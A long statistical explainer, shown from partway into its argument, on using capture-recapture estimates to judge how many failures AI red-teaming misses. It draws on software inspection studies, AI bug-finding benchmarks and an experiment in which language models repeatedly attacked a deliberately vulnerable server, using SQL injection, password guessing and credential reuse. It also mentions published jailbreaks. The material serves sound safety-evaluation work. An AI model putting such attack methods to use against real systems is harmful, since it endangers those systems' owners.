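In the example, the mean detectability is 0.35, and each failure's detectability is 0.25 above or below that. The variance is therefore 0.0625, and CV² is 0.0625 / 0.1225, or about 0.51. Dividing the 200 failures by 1 + CV² gives an estimate of about 132.

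The same variance also increases the number of failures that both teams miss. If all 200 failures had a detectability of 0.35, the teams would both find 24.5 of them and both miss 84.5. Heterogeneity adds 200 × 0.0625, or 12.5, to each figure, making them 37 and 97. So the larger overlap lowers the estimate while the number of missed failures grows.

Because CV² measures differences in detectability relative to the mean, the bias can stay the same when the amount of testing changes. If both detectabilities are halved, to 0.3 and 0.05, each team finds 35 failures with an overlap of 9.25, and the estimate is still 132. Getting the same estimate from a short exercise and a long one is therefore weak evidence that it is right. More testing does reduce the bias once the teams begin to run out of easy failures. If each team searched twice at the original detectabilities, these would rise to 0.84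 and 0.19, and the estimate would rise to 143.

The next table keeps the 100 easy failures at 0.6 and varies the detectability of the other 100.

| Detectability of the other 100 | Estimated total | Estimated number not found | True number not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 180 | 45 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 132 | 29 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 17 | 114 |
| 0 | 100 | 16 | 116 |

From the second row down, the estimated number of missed failures falls as the true number rises. In the last row, the estimate is an accurate count of the easy failures.

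Using five teams reduces the bias in the example but doesn't remove it. Together the teams found 140 of the 200 failures, and 59 of the 60 they missed are hard. The four estimates from the five lists range from 145.5 to 182.5, so all are too low. Chao's recommended interval, from 152 to 198, ends just below the true total.

### Teams with other strengths

The size and direction of the bias depend on how far the failures that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other. In every row of the table below, each team reports 70 failures.

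| Teams | Overlap | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have detectabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 | 37 | 132 | 200 |
| Team 1 has 0.6 and 0.1, team 2 has 0.1 and 0.6 | 12 | 408 | 200 |
| Team 1 has 0.6 and 0.1, team 2 has 0.35 throughout | 24.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Both have 0.6 and 0.1, and neither can find 50 further failures | 37 | 132 | 250 |

The second row could describe a team of cybersecurity experts and a team of doctors testing a model with 100 failures in each field. Failures that are easy for one team to find are hard for the other, so the covariance is −0.0625 and the estimate is 200 / 0.49, or 408. Together these teams found 128 distinct failures, 25 more than the matched teams in the first row, and missed 72 instead of 97. But the estimate implies that 280 remain. It is too high because the teams found mostly different failures, and a company that relied on it might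 pay for another month of testing.

Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, give a starker example with two equally populous regions. People in region A have a 90 percent chance of being on list 1 and a 10 percent chance of being on list 2, and in region B the chances are reversed. The lists are independent within each region, and each list covers half of the total population. But someone on list 2 has only an 18 percent chance of being on list 1, because that person probably lives in region B. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would give about 2.8 times the true total if applied to both regions together.

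In the third row, the covariance is zero because team 2 is equally likely to find any failure, so the estimate is right. Team 2 could be much better at finding failures in English than in Welsh without causing bias, provided that team 1 is, on average, equally likely to find failures in either language.

The 50 extra failures in the last row are a blind spot that the teams share. They add nothing to either list or to the overlap, so the estimate stays at 132 while the true total rises to 250. In the bias formula, N rises by a quarter and CV² rises from 0.51 to 0.89, and these changes cancel exactly. A better estimator would not help, because the lists would be the same even if the blind spot held 5,000 failures. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that every such total needs an *identifying assumption*,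 an untestable claim about how the cases on the lists relate to those on none. Two models that differ in this assumption can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals.

If only one team has a blind spot, the failures in it still raise the estimate. If team 1 could find each of the extra 50 failures with probability 0.6 and team 2 could find none of them, team 1's list would grow to 100 and the estimate to 189, still well short of the true total of 250.

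### Programs that fail together

The same algebra applies to N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would fail independently, so that most of them would rarely be wrong at once. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independently written programs do not necessarily fail independently.

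Their model gives each input a difficulty, θ, which is the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two independently written programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ². Averaged over the inputs the system receives, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value under independence, and the variance is the excess. The same formula gives the overlap between two teams with the same detectabilities if we replace inputs with failures and "the program fails" with "the team finds it". Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. They illustrate this with two similar coins that come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each has a 50 percent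 chance of tails, but the chance of two tails is 26 percent, compared with 25 percent if the tosses were independent.

Even programs that rarely fail can fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee assumed, for illustration, a spread of difficulty across inputs in which a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, five of them would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with the assumed spread it takes seventeen. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller invented example with five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with a probability of 0.0058, and two fail together with a probability of 0.0037, about 110 times what independence predicts. The paper also describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written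 programs failed together far too often for their failures to be independent.

Littlewood (1996) explains the reasoning in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* with the example of two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. He shows that the second pump's chance of failing rises from its average across conditions to that average plus the variance divided by the average. The same formula gives the success rate that misled us in the red-team example. Team 2 finds an average failure with probability 0.35, but a failure on team 1's list is probably easier to find than average, so team 2 finds it with probability 0.35 + 0.0625 / 0.35, or about 0.53.

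Littlewood also describes a remedy proposed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989), which is to make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the excess is the covariance between the two patterns instead of the variance of one. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Identical patterns are the worst case, so for red teams with the averages and spread in the example, no other pairing of their abilities would give an estimate below 132.

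Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied a closely related model to the search for faults. They found that the value of combining several techniques depends on how good each one is and on how they depend on one another. Testers with opposite strengths are useful for finding as many failures as possible, but the basic two-list estimate of the total number of failures works best when the testers' strengths are unrelated.

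### When one team's work affects the other's

Heterogeneity can correlate two teams' lists even if neither team knows the other exists, whereas direct dependence arises only when one team's findings influence the other's search.

We cannot tell from two teams' counts whether the bias comes from heterogeneity or from one team helping the other. Suppose all 200 failures are equally detectable. Team 1 finds 70 of them, and team 2 would find 51 on its own, including 18 of team 1's. Team 1 shares 26 of its findings with team 2, which confirms and reports them all. Team 2 would have found about seven of the 26 anyway, so the other 19 raise its total from 51 to 70 and the overlap from 18 to 37. These are the same counts that heterogeneity produced, so the estimate is again 132.

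The remedies differ, however. Grouping failures by how easy they are to find can correct for heterogeneity, but it would not help here because every failure is equally easy to find. A record of the 26 findings that team 1 passed to team 2 would help. Removing those findings leaves 44 failures on each list and an overlap of 11, which gives an estimated total of 176. Adding the 26 back gives 202, which differs from 200 only because of rounding.

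Epidemiologists have the same problem when one agency refers people to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines it using drug treatment, arrest and probation lists of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. Some people arrested for possession go on probation, and both parts of the justice system refer people to treatment. Jones and colleagues describe a referred person as "precaptured". They compare counting that person as a recapture to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them as part of the second catch, which provides no information about how many fish are in the water.

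Suppose one list would include a share p of the population without referrals, and a second list refers a share q of its members to the first. By their formula, members of the second list then appear on the first with probability p + q(1 − p), which is 36 percent if p and q are both 20 percent.

Jones and colleagues then simulated a population of 200,000 in which two lists referred people to a third. Treating the lists as independent gave an estimate of 154,400. The usual remedy is a log-linear model, which predicts how many people appear on each combination of lists and can include terms for dependence between particular lists. With a term for every pair, the model gave 173,800, with an interval of 170,300 to 177,600 that excluded the true total. Referrals from two lists into one create a dependence among all three. Analysts normally assume there is no such dependence, because three lists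 supply too few counts to estimate every term. A model that matched the real pattern of referrals gave 198,900. But this model and the pairwise model both fitted the observed counts perfectly, so an analyst could choose correctly between them only by knowing which lists referred people to which others.

A second simulation combined referrals with other kinds of dependence. This time the usual model's estimate of 306,500 was too high. The model that assumed independence gave 199,900, which was almost exactly right, even though its assumption was false and it fitted the counts very poorly. For the real English data, four models that fitted perfectly gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000.

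Red-teaming has its own versions of these links. Some are direct dependence, while others are, strictly speaking, heterogeneity, because even before testing begins they make certain failures easier or harder for a team to find. An organiser can usually learn about both kinds by asking the teams how they worked, so it is still useful to consider them together.

*Published jailbreaks*, prompts already known to get round a model's refusals, make the estimate too low if both teams try them. Suppose 20 of the 200 failures are public and both teams report all 20, while each team has a 30 percent chance of finding any of the other 180. Each list has 74 failures, the overlap is about 36 and the estimate is 151. Removing the public failures from both lists, estimating the rest and adding the 20 back gives 200. If only team 1 reports the public failures, because team 2 considers them too obvious to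 mention, the overlap is about 16 and the estimate is 247. Direct dependence, where one team publishes a jailbreak during the exercise and the other reads it, also lowers the estimate.

*Shared tools* also tend to make the estimate too low. Two teams that run the same attack program will find the same kinds of failures and miss the ones it can't reach. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models this for AI auditors that share components such as a model family or a set of tools. A shared component can make every auditor miss the same fault, and adding more auditors of the same kind does not reduce the chance of a miss below the chance of this happening. If a shared component hid 20 percent of 200 failures from both teams and the teams found the rest independently, the overlap would give an estimate of 160. This is a model, not a measurement,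 but the direction of the bias seems hard to dispute. Using different tools would not remove the bias entirely because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, reviewers who share no components can still miss the same hard cases.

When team 1 hands its findings to team 2, the estimate will be too low if team 2 reports them again and too high if team 2 skips them. The estimate also rises if team 2 uses a finding as a lead to search for related failures that team 1 missed, because team 2's list grows while the overlap stays the same. Team 2 could do all three after a single meeting with team 1.

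*Division of labour* makes the estimate too high when each team concentrates on the kinds of failure it is assigned. The cybersecurity experts and doctors who produced an estimate of 408 still had some chance of finding failures in each other's fields. If they had searched only their own, their two lists of 70 failures would not have overlapped, and Chapman's formula would have given an estimate of 5,040. Dividing the work by something unrelated to the failures, such as morning and evening shifts, would not bias the estimate.

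Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In the original example, with detectabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, if team 2 hears about 19 of the 37 shared failures and leaves them off its list, the lists have 70 and 51 entries, the overlap is 18, and the estimate is 198. Heterogeneity still lowers the estimate, but the missing entries raise it by nearly the same amount. The company could not tell from the three counts that its nearly correct total was an accident.

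## How large is the bias where it has been measured?

No published red-teaming exercise on an AI system seems to report a capture-recapture total, so the size of the correlation bias in that setting is unknown. Measuring it would be hard because it requires the true number of failures, and nobody has a complete list for a real model. The nearest evidence comes from software. Engineers have tested the estimators on documents whose defects they already knew, and AI researchers have recorded how much repeated runs of AI agents overlap when the agents look for bugs in code or attack a computer. Because the agents' targets are ordinary software, these results show how AI testers behave but are only weak evidence of how an AI system's own failures would behave.

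### Documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. In each, 12 or 13 software professionals listed the defects they found in requirements documents, which describe in ordinary language what a program must do. Two of the documents were teaching examples, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and two were specifications for satellite ground software. The experimenters had put real defects back into all four, using mistakes that the writers of the teaching documents had made and mistakes that NASA had discovered later in development. The experimenters changed a few sentences in the documents between the experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted them as eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors.

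To find out how the number of inspectors matters, they formed "virtual inspections" from every possible group of inspectors who had read the same document. Six inspectors make 15 different pairs and 20 different groups of three. For each group they calculated the total with six estimators and compared it with the known number of defects. The relative error is the difference between the two as a share of the known number, so an estimate of 10 for a document with 20 defects has an error of −50 percent. These are the medians for three of the estimators:

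| Estimator | Allows for differences in | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal detectability | Nothing | −36% | −28% |
| Lincoln-Petersen, extended for three lists | Inspectors' skill | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife | How easy defects are to find | −52% | −28% |

When the total is underestimated, the entire error is in the number of defects that nobody found. If two inspectors found eight of the 20 defects in a document, an error of −45 percent would give an estimated total of 11. Three defects would appear to be left when there are really 12.

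The same formula had a somewhat larger error with real inspectors than the −34 percent in the invented model with 200 failures. If heterogeneity caused all of the inspectors' error, the squared coefficient of variation would be about 0.81, compared with 0.51 in the invented model. With two equally large groups of defects, the easy ones would then be about 19 times as detectable as the hard ones, compared with six times in the invented model. The real ratio was probably lower, because very short lists tend to give low estimates even when all defects are equally detectable. Also, in 27 of the 139 pairs, the two inspectors had no defect in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen formula gave no estimate. Leaving out those pairs, which would have produced the highest totals, pulls the median down.

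With two inspectors, the equal-detectability estimator had the best median in the table despite making the most unrealistic assumption, which surprised Briand and colleagues. Algebra explains part of this result. For two lists, the equal-detectability estimate is the square of their average length divided by the overlap, which is never smaller than the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Both estimates were too low, so the larger one was closer to the truth. The jackknife estimate for two inspectors is the number of defects found plus half the number found by only one of them, so it can't exceed one and a half times the number found. It is therefore always too low when the inspectors find less than two thirds of the defects.

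Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20 percent in either direction too large for practical use. They concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the estimators that allow for differences between defects had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Also allowing for differences between inspectors did not clearly improve accuracy, possibly because all the inspectors were experienced. A group that mixed experts with trainees might need an estimator that allows for both kinds of difference.

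For four or five inspectors, they recommended the jackknife. Its average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chao's estimator for unequal detectability, but Chao's estimator sometimes failed badly. It divides by the number of doubletons, so it is undefined when there are none, which happened in about 4 percent of cases even with four or more inspectors. When there are very few doubletons, the estimate can be far too high. In one case with two inspectors, it was about four times the true number. For example, ten singletons and one doubleton in a document with 15 defects would give an estimate of 11 + 100 / 2, or 61.

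These errors are smaller than they would be for two testers, but they describe the median group. Half the groups did worse, and a company has only one group, so its error could be larger. The invented model fits the pattern quite well. With five teams, the two jackknife estimates were 14 and 9 percent too low.

### Correcting the error with past results

Briand and colleagues tested whether estimates that are usually too low by a known percentage can be corrected by scaling them up. For each document, they took the median error on the other seven and multiplied the estimate by the factor that would have cancelled that error. An estimator that is typically 52 percent too low would need a factor of about two.

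Scaling necessarily improved the medians, but multiplying an estimate by two also doubles its random error. With two inspectors, scaling raised the variance of the jackknife by a factor of about 3.7, and at least half of the scaled estimates were still off by more than 20 percent. With three inspectors, the overall results looked satisfactory until Briand and colleagues examined the documents one at a time. The scaled estimate was still too low where the original had been much too low, and it was too high where the original had been nearly right. The bias varied too much between documents for a single factor to correct it, even though the same kind of professional at one organisation had read them all. A factor learned on one AI model would probably work no better on the next.

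The eight documents are two versions of four originals, and the virtual inspections reuse the same inspectors many times, so the 139 pairs contain much less information than 139 separate inspections would. The satellite specifications may also have had defects that NASA never discovered, in which case the true totals were higher and the estimates were even further below them.

### Inspections with a different result

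Most of the other inspection studies that Briand and colleagues review found that estimators give totals that are too low when they don't allow for heterogeneity. In 1995 Wohlin and others planted 38 spelling and grammar errors in a text and had people look for them, and the estimate was again too low. They tried to correct it by dividing the errors into two groups according to how many people had found each one, but the data could not show where to draw the line. Drawing it at 40 percent of the inspectors improved the estimate but left it too low, while separating the errors found by only one person from the rest made it too high.

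In inspections of C programs, Runeson and Wohlin got estimates that were consistently too high. They thought this was because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. That is plausible, because an estimate cannot be lower than the number already found. If inspectors have found 29 of 30 defects, the estimate can be too low by at most one, but there is no limit on how far it can be too high. The finding is therefore compatible with a strong downward bias in searches that leave a lot undiscovered, as red-teaming a large language model probably does.

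Researchers also disagree about the jackknife. Vander Wiel and Votta, who brought capture-recapture to design reviews, found in a simulation that it tended to greatly overestimate the total, and they preferred the estimator that allows only for differences in skill between inspectors. Briand and colleagues saw no such tendency in their data, which came from real inspectors and from documents with far fewer defects than the 100 in the simulation. An organisation that plans to use the jackknife on a few hundred failures has some reason to worry that the estimate could be too high or too low.

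The early researchers at Bell Labs didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak evidence, since inspectors who have all overlooked the same defects will find a low estimate plausible. But inspectors' judgement may be better than that suggests. Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which people estimated what share of the defects their own inspection had found, and the median error was zero. The median can be zero even when people make large overestimates and underestimates, and a guess is hard for others to check. Still, it would take a red team almost no effort to write down its own guess before anyone calculates the overlap.

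### When the error changes the decision

A company deciding only whether to keep testing can tolerate a wrong total if it leads to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of an inspection that found 20 of a document's 30 defects, or 67 percent. The organisation requires its inspections to find at least 57 percent. An estimator that is 20 percent too low gives a total of 24 defects, which makes the share found 83 percent. Both shares are above 57 percent, so the organisation correctly accepts the inspection.

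El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors looking for 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions, 1,000 times each. The conditions varied the share of hard defects, the gap between hard and easy ones, and each inspector's skill. To decide whether to inspect again, they used two thresholds for the share of defects found: 57 percent, the average for code inspections in a literature review, and 70 percent, for organisations that aim higher. Chapman's estimator did best. It led to the right decision relatively often and did better than the usual practice of never inspecting twice.

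Their detection probabilities also show when the decision goes wrong. In one group of conditions, each inspector has a 72 percent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one. Putting the expected counts into the Lincoln-Petersen formula, which differs little from Chapman's here, gives these results:

| Share of defects that are hard | Defects found | Estimated total (true total 30) | Estimated share found | True share found |
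|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 30 | 92% | 92% |
| One third | 20.0 | 22.1 | 90% | 67% |
| Two thirds | 12.3 | 14.6 | 84% | 41% |

The estimated share hardly changes while the true share falls by more than half. When a third of the defects are hard, the organisation makes the right decision if its threshold is 57 percent and the wrong one if its threshold is 70 percent. When two thirds are hard, it wrongly stops with either threshold.

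Under the usual practice of never inspecting twice, an organisation accepts every document, and an estimate that is too low also leads it to accept. Where correlation bias is worst, an organisation using Chapman's estimator therefore tends to make the same mistake as one with no estimator, so the estimator's advantage has to come from other conditions. In half of the 48 conditions, all defects were equally hard to find. How often the estimator would help a real organisation depends on how closely its defects resemble those cases.

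### AI agents that look for bugs

PROBE, the benchmark by Paina and colleagues, gives a much larger set of overlaps. Agents built on ten language models searched the frozen code of its projects, which include web frameworks, a mathematics library and tools for handling PDF files. The researchers then compared the agents' findings with the 2,457 bugs maintainers later fixed.

An agent that received a whole project and a simple request to audit it found less than 1 percent of those bugs. The researchers therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and started a separate session for each group, which raised the share found roughly tenfold. Even so, the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found only 20.8 percent, and at most 8.1 percent of any configuration's findings matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed. False alarms explain only a small part of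 the low match rate. A panel of language models, whose verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's, confirmed 84 percent of the unmatched findings it examined as real bugs, so the agents and the maintainers were mostly finding different bugs.

Repeated runs of the same agent overlapped much more. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times, with the same instructions and groups of files. On average, 57 percent of the findings from one Luna run also appeared in another Luna run. For Muse Spark, the figure was 63 percent.

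Paina and colleagues do not use these overlaps to estimate a total, but rough arithmetic with their averages shows how much such an estimate would depend on who the testers are. An average Luna run produced 2,774 findings, which included 7.6 percent of the bugs that the maintainers fixed.

| Lists compared | Length of each list | Overlap | Lincoln-Petersen total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Luna runs | 2,774 and 2,774 | about 1,580 | about 4,900 |
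| One Luna run and the maintainers' fixes | 2,774 and 2,457 | about 187 | about 36,000 |

The code is the same in both rows, and so is the agent. Changing the other tester multiplies the estimate by more than seven.

The lower total is certainly too low, because all ten Luna runs together produced 7,472 distinct findings. The estimate from two runs is at least a third below that count. Both figures include false findings, so the comparison does not depend on how many are real. Muse Spark shows a smaller gap in the same direction. With an average of 8,372 findings per run and an overlap of 63 percent, two runs imply a total of about 13,300, but five runs found 15,233. These averages include duplicates within each run. Merging the duplicates would lower both two-run estimates by 5 to 7 percent and slightly widen the gaps.

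The assumption that all findings are equally detectable still fails with more runs. Paina and colleagues fitted a model with that assumption to all ten Luna runs and estimated a total of 7,577 findings, about 105 more than the runs had already found. Yet the last five runs had added 1,783 new findings. A model that assumes an unlimited number of rare findings fitted the counts far better.

The higher total, 36,000, is also inaccurate. Some of the agent's findings are wrong, and so are some of the reference bugs. An AI audit rejected 8.5 percent of the reference bugs, and a human check of 100 rejected 12. The panel rejected 11 percent of the Luna findings it decided. If we discard that share of all Luna's findings and 10 percent of the reference bugs, but keep every match, the total falls to about 29,000, which is still about six times the lower estimate. The difference between agents and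 maintainers creates a larger uncertainty. If the bugs that are easy for one to find tend to be hard for the other, the estimate is too high, as it was for the invented teams of cybersecurity experts and doctors.

The true total is unknown, so the estimates cannot be checked against it. Paina and colleagues estimated how many bugs the maintainers would eventually fix by modelling how quickly fixes tailed off. Three curves fitted the 18 months of recorded fixes fairly similarly, but their estimates were about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000.

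### Agreement within a type of bug

One possible explanation for the excess agreement between runs is that agents specialise in certain types of bug. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons make up 18.5 percent of agents' findings but 9.9 percent of maintainers' fixes. Cases where a program handles some kinds of valid input but fails to handle another make up 7.7 percent of findings and 18 percent of fixes. If specialisation were the whole explanation, the excess agreement would disappear once we compared only bugs of the same type.

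For each of 28 types of bug, Paina and colleagues measured the share of one Luna run's findings that another Luna run repeated, and the share of the maintainers' bugs that a Luna run found. They then divided the first share by the second. The ratio would be 1 if the runs agreed with each other no more than with the maintainers. The median ratio was 6.3 and the lowest was 2.9.

The ratio would measure correlation bias directly if, within a type, the maintainers' fixes were a random sample of all the bugs. The share of the fixed bugs that an agent finds would then equal the bugs' average detectability, and the share of its finds that a second run repeats would equal that average multiplied by 1 + CV². In the invented red-team model, these shares are 0.35 and 0.53, so the ratio is about 1.5. With a ratio of 6.3, two runs of the agent would give an estimate of only 16 percent of the true total.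 But maintainers do not fix a random sample, so part of the ratio probably reflects their own preferences, and 16 percent is best read as a sign of how bad the bias could be.

These preferences seem to come from how each side finds bugs. The agents mostly inspect code, while maintainers often learn of a bug after someone runs the program and it goes wrong. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of an operating system, made up 10.8 percent of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7 percent of the agents' findings. For bugs that someone has to see on a screen or in a document, the figures were 3.8 and 0.7 percent. In red-teaming, there might be a similar difference between testers who send prompts to a model and customers who use it for months in their own work.

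Using agents built on different models helps less than one might hope, because models from several companies find the same bugs easy. Paina and colleagues counted how many of nine Luna runs had found each of the maintainers' bugs, then looked at how often other models found it. Other models found a bug 5 percent of the time if no Luna run had found it and 87 percent of the time if all nine had. If they had found bugs at random within each type, the rate would have stayed between 12 and 17 percent however many Luna runs had found the bug. Maintainers thought these bugs were worth fixing, so shared false alarms cannot explain much of the pattern.

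People show the same tendency. Separate human programmers wrote the 27 programs that failed together so often in Knight and Leveson's experiment of 1986.

### Four hundred attacks on one computer

PROBE repeated only two of its configurations, and none more than ten times. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, describes a simpler experiment with many more repetitions. Four language models each attacked the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. The server had three known weaknesses: a web shop that was open to SQL injection (slipping database commands into a search box), a login with an easily guessed password, and a file server that let anyone in. All four models were well behind the leading ones by the time of the experiment in March 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the variation in those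 rates is relevant here.

| Model | Runs that exploited the web shop | Guessed the login | Listed the files | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 83 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44 | 42 | 79 | 25 |

Heterogeneity between the three weaknesses was small. It was greatest for Qwen, where the bias formula still gives 2.7 weaknesses against a true number of three. This is the most favourable result in any of these studies, but the study's design made it likely, because the instructions named suitable attack tools and listed the stages of the attack in order. Nothing on the server was obscure. A model's failures would be equally easy to count if all of them were well known.

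Some runs were also more successful overall than others. If Gemini's success with each weakness were independent of its success with the others, only about one run in 1,000 would find nothing, but eight of its 100 runs did. Those eight stopped early, while nearly all the others found every weakness. This variation does not create correlation bias, but it makes results erratic, because two runs have no overlap if either is one of the eight.

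A run can also find no failure for reasons unrelated to the search. In 39 of Claude's runs, the provider's servers were overloaded and the attack ended early or lost some of its steps. Erdem first recorded these errors as refusals by the model and corrected this only after reading the full logs. In a detection table, they would all have looked like failures that the tester had missed.

In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences, yet it got into the file server in all but two runs. Testers whose methods look varied can still keep making the same finding, so varied methods are poor evidence that their detections are independent.

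In 57 of Qwen's runs and 49 of GPT-4o-mini's, the model took a password it had found on the file server and tried it on the login, although nothing in the instructions suggested this. Claude and Gemini never did so in 200 runs. Erdem cannot tell whether the models themselves or the control program caused the difference, since the program kept more of the earlier conversation for some models than for others. Either way, Claude and Gemini, as Erdem had set them up, would both have missed a weakness that only a reused password could expose, and comparing more of their runs would not have revealed it.

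## How does dividing failures into strata correct the bias?

The estimate of 132 was too low because both teams' lists consisted mostly of easy failures. If the company could tell easy failures from hard ones, it could apply the Lincoln-Petersen formula to each group separately and add the two results. Statisticians call each such group a *stratum*.

| | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Found by both | Estimated total |
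|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 60 | 60 | 36 | 100 |
| Hard failures | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of the two strata | | | | 200 |
| Both kinds in one calculation | 70 | 70 | 37 | 132 |

The sum of the estimates equals the true total, and dividing the failures into strata took no extra testing. The formula works within each stratum because all the failures there are equally detectable. The ten hard failures that team 1 found are a fair sample of all the hard ones, so team 2 found the same share of them, one in ten, as of the 90 that team 1 missed.

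Strata can also correct an estimate that is too high. The invented cybersecurity experts and doctors each listed 70 failures, with 12 in common, which gave an estimate of 408. In each field, one team found 60 failures, the other found ten, and six were on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 10 / 6 = 100 failures for each field, or 200 in total.

Chandra Sekar and Deming proposed this remedy in a 1949 article on estimating birth and death rates. Their technique compares two records of the same events, such as an official register and a sample survey, according to the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. In *Using Information from Demographic Analysis in Post-Enumeration Survey Estimation*, Bell (1992) credits the two with pointing out the bias that heterogeneity causes and suggesting strata to reduce it.

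### What strata remove

The covariance that causes the bias has two parts, and stratifying removes one of them. Let w be a stratum's share of all the failures, and let a and b be the average detectabilities in that stratum for team 1 and team 2. Let A and B be the same averages over the whole model. Within a stratum, the average of p₁p₂ is ab plus the covariance there. Averaging this over the strata and subtracting AB gives

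Cov(p₁, p₂) = Σ w × Cov(p₁, p₂ within the stratum) + Σ w × (a − A)(b − B).

The stratified estimate applies the earlier bias formula to each stratum separately. For a model with many failures, it therefore tends to

Σ wN / (1 + Cov(p₁, p₂ within the stratum) / (ab)).

The differences between strata, (a − A)(b − B), no longer appear. If the covariance within every stratum is zero, the estimates add up to N however much the strata differ. In the example, the whole covariance of 0.0625 lies between the strata, so stratifying removes all of the bias.

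Each of those differences is a product that equals zero if either team finds the same share of the failures in every stratum. A characteristic is therefore useful for defining strata only to the extent that it predicts detectability for both teams.

Real strata are never perfectly uniform. Suppose half the hard failures had a detectability of 0.19 and the other half 0.01. The average would still be 0.1 and each team would find ten, but the expected overlap in the hard stratum would be 1.81 instead of 1, and the estimate for that stratum would be 55. The stratified total would be 155, which is better than the 130 from a single calculation but well short of 200.

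Bell derives a simple expression for the bias that also covers direct dependence. It uses the *cross-product ratio*, which is the number of failures that both teams found times the number that neither found, divided by the product of the numbers that each team alone found. In the example, this is 37 × 97 / (33 × 33), or about 3.3. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number missed is the true number divided by this ratio, so here it is 97 / 3.3, or about 29. Within each stratum, the ratio is exactly 1: 36 × 16 / (24 × 24) for easy failures and 1 × 81 / (9 × 9) for hard ones.

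### The price of a small stratum

The estimate of 100 hard failures depends on a single shared finding. Each hard failure has a 1 percent chance of being on both lists, so the chance that the teams share none of the 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The table shows what happens to the hard stratum if each team finds ten failures in it.

| Hard failures on both lists | Probability | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman |
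|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | undefined | 120 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 18% | 50 | 39 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 33 or less | 29 or less |

Chapman's estimator comes closest to the truth when the two teams' lists have no failures in common. Its average over all possible pairs of random ten-failure lists is about 74, with a standard deviation of 34. Adding the estimate for the easy stratum brings the average total to 174, so a stratified estimate can be too low even if the strata are perfect.

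Without strata, the estimate varies much less, but around the wrong number. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared distance from 200) is about 68, compared with 44 for the stratified estimate. Stratifying is still worthwhile here, but much less so than the sum of exactly 200 suggests.

If the strata differ less, merging them may be better. For two groups of equal size, the bias from merging depends only on the ratio between their detectabilities, as long as that ratio is the same for both teams.

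| Detectability of the easier group relative to the harder | Merged estimate as a share of the true total |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 96% |
| 2 times | 90% |
| 3 times | 80% |
| 6 times | 66% |

Suppose an analyst suspects that half the hard failures have a detectability of 0.12 and the other half 0.08. Keeping them together makes the hard stratum's estimate about 4 percent too low. Splitting them would give expected overlaps of 0.72 and 0.32, and an 86 percent chance that at least one of the two new strata has no overlap. Keeping them together is clearly right here. Merging strata is also harmless, apart from any loss of detail, when they differ in detectability for only one team.

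The analyst should merge a sparse stratum with the one closest to it in detectability, which will usually be another hard one. The analyst should also decide on mergers from the expected overlaps, before seeing the actual ones. Merging the hard stratum into the easy one only if the hard stratum's overlap turns out to be zero would replace a total of about 220 with one of about 136, so this rule would discard high estimates and keep low ones.

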